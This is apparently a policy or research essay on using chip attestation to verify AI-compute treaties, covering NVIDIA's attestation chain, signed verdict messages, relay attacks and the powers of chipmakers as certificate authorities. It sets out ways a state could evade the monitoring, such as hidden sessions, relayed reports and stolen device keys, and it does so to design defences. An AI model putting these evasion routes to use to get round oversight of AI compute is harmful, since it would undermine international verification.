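The attestation key follows the DICE pattern. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives the attestation key pair from a secret stored in its fuses at the factory and measurements of particular firmware. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the public key, and the private key signs the reports. Gu and colleagues extracted the certificates and reports from a working H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's software, so the chain's existence is well established.

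The chip derives its key internally, and no certificate can confirm this, because a randomly chosen key would look the same from outside. The verifying state could partly test for derivation on a sample chip by loading one approved firmware version, then another, then the first again, and checking that the public key changed and then changed back. A chip that passed could still be storing a key for each version, which is much weaker than deriving them.

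### Reference values and reproducible builds

The verifying state can use a measurement only if it knows which hash to expect. For its GPUs, NVIDIA publishes these reference values in signed files for each release of the driver and of the board's start-up firmware. A verifier compares them with the measurements in the report during appraisal. Some measurements, however, have no published reference value. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* marks which of the ConnectX-8 network card's measurements are in the reference file, and some are not.

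Nertney and Mandakolathur describe attestation as confirming that hardware vendors "did the right thing". In a treaty, it would confirm only that the chip runs the code NVIDIA released. The rival state would still have to find out whether that code is trustworthy.

Even if the chipmaker publishes its source code, the text that programmers write, the verifying state still has to check that the chip runs that code. A chip runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. The chipmaker could provide harmless source code along with the hash of a different program, so reviewers have to compile the source themselves and compute the hash of the result. If it matches the hash in the chip's report, the chip is running the code they read.

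This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same binary. Ordinary build tools often insert the date or the name of a folder, which changes the hash. Developers can remove such differences and specify the exact version of every tool. The reviewers also have to examine the compiler, since it could insert a function that is absent from the source. They cannot produce the chipmaker's signature, but they can copy it from the released file onto their own or leave it out of the measurement.

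Cloud companies have not solved this problem completely. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on the Ethereum research forum, Google publishes the firmware binary for its protected virtual machines and signs the expected measurement, but it has not published the source. Outsiders can confirm which binary is running but must reverse-engineer it to learn what it does. Microsoft has published the source of the corresponding layer on Azure, but outsiders cannot rebuild the binary and match it to the one running on a machine.

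A public record of approved hashes helps a little, because a company that uses one would find it harder to run a special version of its software for one target without leaving a trace. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system in which the user's phone compares a server's measurements with a record held by a third party. But the record doesn't show what the listed programs do, and Gloria Z argues that everything in a deployment should come from an artefact that the public can audit.

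NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and attestation tools, but Gu and colleagues report that most of the components behind confidential computing remain closed, either inside the GPU or available only as binaries. A rival state could reverse-engineer those binaries, but it would have to repeat much of the work for every release. It could also ask to read the source code in a guarded room at the chipmaker's offices, though the chipmaker would worry about its trade secrets. If allowed in, the state should also compile the code there, on a computer that both sides have inspected, because the chipmaker's own machine might display one program and compile another.

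Baker and colleagues would rather change the hardware. They call for carefully vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, and for their use in leading AI chips. That would make the first stages much easier to review, but the closed firmware would remain in the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be true. If an open secure element gets its figures on the chip's activity from the GSP, closed firmware on the GSP could supply false figures, and the secure element would sign a false "pass" even though it was working correctly.

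### Settings and tables outside the measurement

Even a perfect match covers only what the designers chose to measure. Meta runs WhatsApp's AI features in protected virtual machines meant to hide users' messages from Meta. Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and reported 28 problems, eight of them severe, in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The system loaded configuration files after taking the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have run malicious code while the attestation stayed valid. The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system, and a malicious host could have used them to reach protected memory.

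Meta fixed both problems. It now restricts what the configuration files may contain, and its boot code checks the tables so that tampering changes the measurement. The weakness also existed outside WhatsApp. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious cloud provider could use ACPI to run its own code inside Linux and Windows virtual machines without affecting their attestation.

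A measurement's name can also be misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer on NVIDIA's forum reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. The reply explained that the "driver" measurement covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The driver itself runs on the server's main processor, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check it. If a verdict depended on figures from the driver, the verifying state would also need an attestation from the main processor.

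Trail of Bits advises developers to measure every piece of data that a protected system loads, or treat it as hostile. For a treaty chip, the measured data should include the length of the reporting period and the threshold in the agreed rule. Otherwise, the host state could change either one and every hash would still match. Activity logs are harder to verify because they change constantly and have no reference value, so the verdict program would have to check them for signs of tampering.

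### After start-up

A boot measurement describes the code at the moment it loaded. Monday's verdict covers a whole week, and several things can happen in between.

The host state could run other firmware for most of the week, then restart the chip with the approved version before the report is due. The registers reset at each start, so they would hold no trace of the earlier session. The report could include a count of restarts that no software can reduce, and the verdict program could report how many hours it ran that week. DICE adds some protection if the program encrypts and authenticates its records with a key derived from its own secret, because firmware with a different hash cannot then read those records or forge new ones.

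An attacker might also change the system without restarting it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's hardware prevents any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset. If that is correct, the host state cannot simply overwrite the code, but it may still be able to change the data the code uses or switch on a mode that weakens the protection. On AMD processors, researchers turned on debug mode in a protected virtual machine after it had passed attestation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*. AMD published guidance in April 2026. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the status of secure boot and debugging among its attestation results, but a change made after one report would appear only in the next.

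Approved firmware may also contain mistakes. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA encrypts the commands between the driver and the GSP but leaves some of the bookkeeping data that accompanies them unprotected. Someone who controls the server might therefore be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The firmware was NVIDIA's own release, so its hashes would match the reference values.

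With DICE, a serious bug can also expose the key. If an attacker breaks into approved firmware while it is running and copies its secret, they can use another computer to sign reports that appear to come from that chip running that firmware. The copied secret will still work after the chip is restarted and its memory wiped, because the chip will derive the same key again. Only an update to the measured code gives the chip a new key, and the verifying state then has to stop accepting the old version.

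## How the verifying state checks a signed verdict

The verifying state's technical agency has received chip 48213's report for the week, with the result "pass". Nobody has built a procedure for checking treaty verdicts, but NVIDIA has one for checking reports from its data-centre accelerators, and a treaty could reuse most of it.

### NVIDIA's procedure, step by step

In the steps below, the agency takes the role of NVIDIA's customer. The steps follow the H100 process that Gu and colleagues reconstructed, with some details from NVIDIA's list of checks. Before the first report arrives, the agency needs trusted copies of two NVIDIA root certificates, one for chips and one for reference values.

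1. **Send a nonce.** The chip must include this number in its report.
2. **Collect five certificates.** The chip supplies its attestation certificate and its device identity certificate. The driver on the host state's server supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates.
3. **Replace the root.** The agency throws away the root certificate it received and uses its own copy. The host state controls the driver, so it could otherwise send a chain made entirely by itself, in which every signature was valid.
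4. **Check the chain.** The root key must have signed the model certificate, the model key the provisioner certificate, and the provisioner key the device identity certificate. The device identity key must have signed the attestation certificate. None of the five may have expired.
5. **Check for revocation.** The agency asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates.
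6. **Check the report itself.** The public key in the attestation certificate must fit the report's signature, and the nonce must be the one the agency sent. The certificate also contains a firmware identifier, which must match the report.
7. **Get the reference values.** The report names the versions of the driver and the board's start-up firmware. For each one, the agency gets NVIDIA's signed file of reference values, the reference integrity manifest, and checks its signature through a separate certificate chain that ends in the second local root.
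8. **Compare the measurements.** The agency compares the report's 64 records with the values that the manifests allow. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.
9. **Check the settings.** Secure boot should be on and debugging off.

NVIDIA's current documentation largely matches this account. The third version of NVIDIA's list gives separate results for the certificate chains, the signature, the nonce, the manifests and the measurements. It also includes a check that the two manifests never set a value for the same record, which Gu and colleagues do not describe. If both manifests set a value, the agency wouldn't know which one to apply.

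The figure of 64 records and the full list of five certificates come only from the H100 that Gu and colleagues tested, although the list is consistent with the device root and two tiers of intermediate certificates that NVIDIA (2023) publishes. The documentation for newer chips is less consistent. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for one Blackwell GPU as identical to Hopper's, but the list of checks still requires the chip to be an Ampere or a Hopper. A verifying state should settle such details by testing its own Blackwell chip.

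Under a treaty, the agency would also have to look up the device identity key in the register of declared chips, and it should accept only firmware hashes that the parties approved after their own review.

In NVIDIA's process, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state once all the checks succeed, and the GPU then accepts work. Under a treaty, the user is the host state, so a working GPU doesn't show that anyone outside the country has accepted its report.

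### What the verdict message should contain

NVIDIA's report identifies the chip and its firmware but gives no account of what the chip has computed. To turn it into a verdict, the secure element would have to sign some additional information. A message with eight fields would be enough:

| Field | Content | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Hash of the chip's device identity public key | The host state could file an idle chip's "pass" under a busy chip's number |
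| Firmware measurements | The measurement records, or one hash of them all | Altered firmware could write "pass", and a genuine chip would sign it |
| Agreed rule | Hash of the rule, including its threshold | The chip could correctly report a "pass" on a weaker rule |
| Period covered | Start and end times | The result for one quiet night could stand for the whole week |
| Counter | A number that rises by one with each verdict | The host state could withhold a "fail" without leaving a gap in the numbering |
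| Nonce | The number that the verifying state sent | The host state could set the chip's clock forward and stockpile a "pass" for each coming week |
| Previous verdict | Hash of the last verdict from this chip | The host state could give two governments different versions of the same week |
| Result | Pass or fail | The message would say nothing about compliance |

The first field partly repeats the certificates, which already tie the signing key to one chip. It is still useful because the parties will archive these messages, and somebody may later separate them from their certificates.

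The previous-verdict field protects the record if the counter fails. Suppose the host state manages to restore the chip's memory to an earlier state, so that the chip signs two different versions of verdict 41. Each of two governments receives one of them. Verdict 42 contains

H(verdict 41),

which can match only one version. The other government will see the mismatch as soon as it receives verdict 42. The host state could avoid this by keeping two separate histories going, with a different verdict 42 for each government. But each verdict depends on the one before it, so the two governments could expose the fraud by comparing a single recent hash.

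The message is short. Its eight fields take up about 250 bytes if the hashes are 384 bits long and a single hash covers all the firmware records. A common type of signature adds 96 bytes. Ten thousand chips would produce about 3.5 megabytes a week, not counting the certificates and the full measurement records. The fields need no encryption, so the host state's officials can read each message before releasing it and confirm that it contains no commercial or military secrets.

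One signature should cover all eight fields. If the chip signed its firmware report and its verdict separately, the host state could save a false "pass" from altered firmware, restart with the approved version and send the old verdict with the new firmware report. Both signatures would be genuine. If separate signatures are unavoidable, the chip should sign the verdict with a firmware-dependent DICE key, which altered firmware cannot obtain.

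Two existing standards cover parts of this message. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF, specifies how one component in a computer requests certificates and signed measurements from another. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the developer describes the driver using an SPDM request to get the GPU's report. The reply has room for the chipmaker's own data, where NVIDIA puts version numbers. A chipmaker could put the verdict there, and the signature on the reply would cover both the verdict and the measurements.

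The Entity Attestation Token, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2025 as RFC 9711, is a more general format. A token is a signed list of labelled statements about a device. The standard defines labels for items such as the nonce, the device's identifier, its measurements and its number of restarts. It has no label for the hash of a treaty rule or of a previous verdict, but the parties could define their own labels and specify in a "profile" which labels every message must contain.

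NVIDIA already uses several of the token's standard labels, though for a different purpose. The tokens in its documentation contain the checking software's conclusions, such as whether the measurements matched, whereas a treaty verdict has to be evidence signed by the chip itself. It would make sense to use SPDM to get the message out of the chip and the token format to store it and send it abroad.

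### Tying the report to one machine

A matching nonce shows that some chip signed the report recently, but not where that chip is. Suppose an inspector stands in front of a server in hall B, whose chips the host state never declared, and sends it a nonce. The server forwards the nonce to a compliant chip in hall A and returns that chip's report, in which every signature and measurement is correct. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, researchers used a similar method to present another machine's GPU report.

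The report is still true of the chip in hall A, and it misleads inspectors only if they take it as a report on the server in hall B. Good record-keeping therefore solves much of the problem when the verdict is about the accelerator's own activity. The register should give each chip's location, and inspectors should compare the identity in the report with the entry for that rack. They should also count the chips, because a hall with 1,000 accelerators and 900 registered identities has 100 that cannot provide a verifiable report of their own.

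If the verdict relies on figures from the driver, which runs on the server's main processor, the verifying state needs evidence beyond record-keeping that a particular processor and a particular GPU were working together. NVIDIA's start-up process provides a basis for this. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Diffie-Hellman exchange between the driver, inside a protected virtual machine, and the GPU's firmware, which lets the two agree on a secret over a line that others can read. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that the two sides derive from that secret on the H100 to protect the traffic between them.

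The parties could use the session to tie the two reports together:

1. The verifying state sends a nonce *N* to the protected virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a report, using a new nonce *N*′ = H(*N* || *t*), where *t* is a hash of the messages that set up their session.
3. The processor signs its own report, which contains *N*, *t* and a hash of the GPU's report.
4. The verifying state checks both reports and calculates *N*′ for itself.

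A GPU report from an unrelated session would contain the wrong nonce, but this check works only if the software in the virtual machine is on the approved list and nobody else has the processor's signing key. Someone with that key could forge a processor report to match any GPU report. The processor usually comes from Intel or AMD, so the verifying state would have to trust that company's root key as well as NVIDIA's.

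According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), the company's online service checks the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements. However, bundling two valid reports doesn't prove that the two chips were connected. The same article describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. A customer about to send a secret to a server needs little more, but a weekly verdict may cover several sessions. The host state could detach a GPU mid-week and attach it to another virtual machine, so the verdict should identify every session it covers.

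*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a way to recognise a GPU without a vendor's key. A GPU contains many small processors at different distances from its memory. A test program times memory reads from each one, and the pattern of delays serves as a fingerprint. In a six-hour run at full load, the delays typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles. The method told two Blackwell GPUs apart without error, but they were different products, and for chips of the same model Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

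A treaty body could record each chip's fingerprint when it registers the chip, so a reply relayed from a different chip would show the wrong fingerprint. But the host state could record the fingerprint too, and unless the test program ran in a protected environment, the server could return the recorded fingerprint without measuring anything.

### Groups of GPUs

Large training runs use thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data, so the verifying state also needs to know which chips worked together. Existing tools can check this for small groups. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a tool for Hopper systems with eight GPUs and four switches that checks each GPU's report, then each switch's, and then whether the devices are connected as expected.

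In the sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the GPUs share one nonce and the switches share another. Users cannot change the tool's rules for accepting results, so a verifying state with its own conditions would have to write its own version. Hopper also does not encrypt data on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, so someone with physical access to those links could read or alter the data even if every device had passed its check.

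Blackwell encrypts NVLink and allows up to eight GPUs in one protected virtual machine. The feature took a while to arrive on the B200. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user could not get NVLink to work in a protected machine with eight GPUs, but later confirmed that it worked with a newer driver. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested such a system with eight B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. With the right configuration, protection made finished models run about 1 to 3 per cent slower and slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent. They assumed the system was secure and measured only the slowdown. They did not measure traffic between servers, which a large training run would depend on.

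NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. But attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system is still a challenge, according to the abstract of an NVIDIA talk at CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference. Each part can also produce several reports of its own. For example, NVIDIA lists separate attesting components in one NVLink switch system for the management controller, a programmable chip, the start-up firmware and the switch firmware.

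A computer can check all these reports quickly, but officials must first decide how to handle partial failures. If 71 GPUs in a rack pass and one doesn't answer, the verifying state has no verdict on that one and may also doubt the GPUs that exchanged data with it. A training run across a hundred racks would often raise this problem. The treaty should therefore require a verdict from each chip, with the group checks as additional evidence of which chips worked together.

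### Chips and sessions that never report

A valid verdict covers one chip, and perhaps only one session on that chip. Gloria Z distinguishes between the accuracy of a data centre's declarations, their compliance with the rule, and their completeness. The procedure so far helps with the first two. But the software that manages virtual machines could start a second one beside the attested one, and neither could see the other. The second could then be used for forbidden work without ever requesting a report.

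Gloria Z gives a rough example of what this could hide. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each of which can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the host state uses 1 per cent of that capacity in secret:

0.01 × 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

The limit is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the "strict threshold" in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The hidden capacity would reach it in

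10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days.

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. Both figures assume the chips always run at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, the run would take about 290 days.

The host state could hide this 1 per cent in two ways. It could keep 100 GPUs from reporting at all, which the verifying state would notice if those GPUs were in the register. Or it could use all 10,000 GPUs for about 14 minutes a day in sessions that it doesn't report, and every chip would still send its verdict on time.

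To catch the second method, the verdict must cover everything the chip did, in every virtual machine and every operating mode. NVIDIA's protected mode is a setting that takes effect at the next restart, so the host state could switch it off temporarily, and the secure element would have to keep counting while it was off. NVIDIA also turns off the GPU's performance counters in its full protected mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, because an attacker could use them to work out what the GPU is doing. The verdict program would therefore need its own count of the chip's work that other software could not read.

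The example also suggests that the treaty should limit the total number of unaccounted-for chips, not their percentage. At the same speed, about 32 GPUs would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year. They make up 0.3 per cent of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, but only 0.003 per cent of a country's stock of one million. A treaty with this threshold would have to set the limit very low.

Broken chips make such a limit difficult to enforce. If 1 per cent of the GPUs are awaiting repair at any time, 100 missing verdicts a week would be normal, and the host state could hide its 100 GPUs among them. The counter and the previous-verdict field help, because the verifying state can refuse a repaired chip until the whole gap is accounted for. Inspectors would need to see or take away chips that never return to service. Chips that the host state bought or made in secret are not in the register,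 so valid verdicts from registered chips will not reveal them.

### Who runs the checking software

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes an online service, run by NVIDIA, that receives the evidence, gets the right manifest, does the check and returns a signed result. A verifying state would have good reasons to refuse to use this service.

The result contains NVIDIA's conclusions, so a state that received only the result could not repeat the checks. An American court or agency might order the company to approve a false report or reject a genuine one, and the signature on the result would be valid in either case. NVIDIA would also learn which chips were reporting and when, and it could cut off access, since the sample commands for its Hopper tool include a customer key that the company issues.

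Running NVIDIA's software locally solves only part of this. The checker usually runs inside the protected virtual machine, which under a treaty would be on the host state's server. NVIDIA's multi-GPU tool can also read evidence from a file, so the host state could collect the evidence and the verifying state could check it at home. But the local checker still needs outside information. Intel, whose attestation service can check NVIDIA GPUs, says that its local option depends on NVIDIA's service for the manifests and the revocation status of certificates. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers a local store of this information for isolated sites, but only by agreement with the company.

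The verifying state would do better to compile its own checker from source code that its experts have read. It can keep the root certificates and manifests on its own computers. The manifests are easy to get from a public NVIDIA service listed by the IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force). Checking for revocation is harder because a saved answer goes out of date.

The host state should have the same checker. If the verifying state rejects a report, both governments can run the checker on the same evidence and find the step at which the report failed. That would protect the host state from a false accusation based on a secret test. Using this checker would also remove NVIDIA's online service from the trusted computing base, though every check would still begin with NVIDIA's root certificate.

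## What the chipmaker can do as certificate authority

The verifying state accepts chip 48213 because a chain of signatures leads from the chip's key to NVIDIA's root key. NVIDIA also signs the firmware and, according to its licence terms (NVIDIA 2026), runs the services that publish reference values, answer revocation queries and check reports. A state that runs its own checker does not need the last service, but NVIDIA still has five separate powers.

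| Power | What it could fake | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a key that belongs to no chip | An entire chip, with its firmware measurements and verdicts | Inspectors who challenge the physical chip; more certificates than chips |
| Sign firmware | An altered program that a genuine chip will run | A measurement that is not on the agreed list |
| Publish reference values | Approval for altered firmware | The parties' own list; governments comparing the files they received |
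| Answer revocation queries | A clean record for a stolen key, or a bad record for a sound one | Contradictory signed answers; for a theft the company hides, only outside evidence |
| Keep copies of device secrets | Any report from a real, registered chip | Two conflicting verdicts from one chip; a whistleblower |

The first power matters most when the host state registers its chips. Suppose the chipmaker answers to the host state and certifies a key that exists only on an ordinary server. The host state registers that key as the identity of an accelerator in hall A, and the accelerator never reports. Inspectors who count 1,000 accelerators and 1,000 identities find nothing wrong. To catch the fraud, they would have to connect their own equipment to a sample of the accelerators and check that each can sign with its registered key.

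Once a chip is registered, a false certificate is much less useful, provided the register lists public keys and not just serial numbers. The company could still issue a second certificate in the name of chip 48213, but the key in it would not match the register. The parties could also require the company to enter every certificate in a public log that allows no deletions, and reject any certificate missing from it.

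Whether measurements expose specially signed firmware depends on how the chip derives its attestation key. AMD's server processors derive it from chip secrets and a firmware version number, according to enclaive's *AMD SEV*, and the firmware can compute the key for its own version or any earlier one. If AMD signed an altered build and gave it the approved build's version number, the altered build should get the same key and could then sign a report that appeared to come from the approved build. A DICE key depends on the hash of the code, so an altered build would get a different key. A treaty should therefore require attestation keys that depend on the code's hash.

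### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA say about device secrets

Copying a device secret leaves no trace in the factory's records, so a verifying state would want to know which secrets each company says it keeps.

Intel has publicly denied keeping a copy of one of the two root secrets fused into processors with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), its system for running protected programs. It says that it generates this secret, the Root Seal Key, at random, burns it into the processor and then removes all traces of it from its own systems. The denial does not cover the Root Provisioning Key, which helps Intel recognise its processors and equip them for attestation. According to older documentation summarised in heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel stores a copy of this key in a hardware security module in a protected data centre. Intel's offline key facility can use this copy to calculate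 the chip's provisioning key just as the chip does, according to *Remote Attestation*, a technical account of SGX. Heise online notes that Intel no longer publishes documentation on the Root Provisioning Key, so its current practice is unclear.

A server with several processors creates new platform keys when it is assembled. The server encrypts these keys and sends them to a registration service, which, according to Intel, generates the public key it will certify. Generating that public key seems to require the ability to compute the private key too, but this is an inference.

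Cloud companies can use an alternative attestation key for AMD chips. As enclaive explains, this key comes from a seed that AMD openly keeps for each company. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a system of hardware security modules that manages the certificates for these keys. A treaty should not accept reports signed with these keys, because AMD has the seeds by design.

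AMD may be able to compute its chips' ordinary keys itself, though the evidence is indirect. AMD's online service issues a separate certificate for each combination of processor and firmware version, according to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) includes a section on fetching certificates in advance for new firmware versions. If AMD can certify a key that the chip has not yet computed, the simplest explanation is that AMD keeps a secret from which it can compute the key. It might instead have collected a long list of public keys at the factory, so the verifying state should ask AMD which explanation is correct.

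NVIDIA does not appear to have said publicly whether it keeps copies of its chips' private keys. Its licence terms allow it to collect information about a customer's GPU, including the "device unique identity key pair", for security and troubleshooting among other purposes. Taken literally, that includes the private key. But Gu and colleagues found that only one security processor on the H100 can read the fuses, so ordinary software on the server should have no private key to send. The phrase was probably meant to cover only the public key and its certificates, but a rival government would still want NVIDIA to correct it before that government signed a treaty.

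A chipmaker may keep copies of device secrets for legitimate reasons. It can use them to recognise its own chips and issue new certificates after a firmware update, which is useful to its customers. But a government could demand that the chipmaker hand over those copies.

### How a government could compel the company

A government can pass a law that openly requires a feature, or it can go to court. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone by producing a special version of its software, which the phone would run only if Apple signed it. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after it got into the phone another way, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far that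 duty extends, but a Chinese chipmaker would struggle to convince the US government that it had refused a request for help.

A government may not need to issue a formal order. Chipmakers depend on their governments for export licences, contracts and subsidies, and officials can informally say what they want in return. Officials can also recruit an employee without telling the company.

The frauds that are hardest to detect also need the fewest people. Altering the firmware for a whole product line would take a team of engineers and produce a hash that outsiders could find. Issuing one false certificate takes only someone with access to an intermediate signing key. Storing device secrets in a file would create a greater risk, since copying a million secrets may take no more people than copying one.

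The signing keys may also be outside headquarters. NVIDIA has a separate certificate authority for each facility that manufactures the trays for its network switches, and these authorities certify the devices directly. If NVIDIA certifies accelerators the same way, a government with power over one factory could get valid certificates without the company's management knowing.

When an American chip runs in China, the Chinese government has to worry about a false failing verdict. If NVIDIA had kept a copy of the chip's secret signing key, the US government could demand it and sign a failing verdict with the same number as a passing verdict from the real chip. Both signatures would be valid. China could show that two versions existed, but it couldn't prove to a third country which one the chip had made, and the US could claim that China had tampered with the chip's counter.

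When a Chinese chip runs in China, Washington has to worry about a false "pass", and such chips are becoming more common. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman's column against new export controls. The column gives no source for the figure. NVIDIA said in August that its revenue from sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, The Standard reported. On these figures, a treaty that relied on American certificates would not cover most of the accelerators China is now adding.

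The United States already treats Chinese chips as a security risk. A 2022 law bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from certain Chinese manufacturers, including SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei. The National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* attributes the law to a fear that adversaries could add hardware backdoors and malicious firmware during production. In February 2026, regulators proposed a rule to implement the law that would cover even cheap off-the-shelf products. Under a treaty, the US government would have to decide whether to believe verdicts signed with keys that a Chinese company had certified.

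### The backdoor dispute of 2025

China raised the opposite worry in 2025, when its cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its chips. American lawmakers had proposed location checks for exported accelerators, and the regulator wanted to know whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems, as TRT World reported.

Writing for NVIDIA in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber said that the company's GPUs do not contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and should not. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip designed to give the government access to the keys. Researchers found flaws in the chip's design, and the built-in access undermined users' confidence. Reber also argued that optional software under the user's control is different from a hardware backdoor.

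The denial is plausible, and no public evidence contradicts it, but it doesn't cover the powers in the table above. A company can forge a certificate or use a stored secret without any hidden function in the chip, so somebody else could still use the identity of a chip with no backdoor. The denial is also a promise about the company's own conduct, which a rival state cannot check.

### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

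NVIDIA now uses its certificates to help the US government check chips abroad. Fleet Intelligence, which the company introduced in 2025, began as a tool for data-centre operators to monitor their own GPUs. The operator installs a program on its servers, and this program can read data but cannot change the machines' settings. NVIDIA says the program collects signed measurements from each GPU, daily or on demand, and sends them to the company's online attestation service, which returns a pass or fail. These checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, while the rest of the service also supports Hopper.

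The version that NVIDIA demonstrated in 2025 estimated a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and the company's servers, according to TRT World. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the general method. A server at a known place sends a challenge, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. However, a nearby computer with a copy of the chip's identity key could reply on time, so the location check depends on the key staying secret.

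At first, customers could choose whether to take part. NVIDIA then made enrolment a condition for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, it announced that some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States would have to use the tool for audits by the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company did not say when the requirement would start or how it would check locations during the audits.

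This arrangement can work for Washington because the auditor and the certificate authority are under the same government. A Chinese agency that received the same reports would have to trust an American company's root key, reference values and pass-or-fail service. Customers install the tool themselves and can read its source code, so it is not a secret backdoor. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it also cannot switch a GPU off. But Reber's defence relied on the user's consent, and some customers now have to accept the tool to get NVIDIA's chips. The company imposed this requirement while Congress was still debating a law on the subject, apparently in response to political pressure alone.

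The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Infobae, Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, has said that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him they could comply, but they put nothing in writing and the company did not confirm his account.

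The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to put it in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill before the measure could become law. Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027, under which each advanced processor would have to verify a licence before connecting. The issuer could then stop a chip from working as well as vouch for it, which is much closer to what China's regulator feared.

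### The case for leaving the chipmaker in charge

The chipmaker knows which chips are genuine. For example, Intel explains that when a server with several processors registers for attestation, the registration service checks each processor against a database of hardware key certificates. A treaty body would have no such database unless the manufacturers supplied one or inspectors worked in the factories. Chipmakers also have working certificate authorities, with secure modules, trained staff and connections to the production line. A new authority would make mistakes, and some could lead it to certify fake chips.

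The company also has a commercial reason to be honest. A false certificate carries the company's signature, so if anyone finds it, the company must either admit the fraud or claim that someone stole its key. Customers could leave in either case. Reber warns that built-in backdoors would fracture trust in American technology, and buyers have turned away from American parts before. After Congress put commercial satellites under military export rules in 1998, foreign manufacturers developed satellites without American components and advertised them as free of those rules, according to Townhall.

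These are good reasons for a customer to trust NVIDIA, but they are much weaker when a state is behind the fraud. If the company is corrupt, it would falsify its own list of genuine chips. Its existing infrastructure may also include stored secrets and factory signing keys, which would be useful to an intelligence service.

The market argument depends on the chance of getting caught. Let *p* be the chance of exposure, *L* the company's loss if that happens, and *R* what its government can make it lose by refusing. A company that cares only about money will refuse when

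*p* × *L* > *R*.

Suppose that exposure would cost the chipmaker $500 billion in future sales. If altering the firmware on every chip carries a 50 per cent chance of exposure, the expected loss is $250 billion, and few governments could threaten a company with more. If the company only has to hand over a few stored keys, the chance might be 1 per cent and the expected loss $5 billion. A government that controls export licences can easily threaten that much. These numbers are invented, but they show why fear of losing customers protects better against altered firmware on every chip than against a few copied keys.

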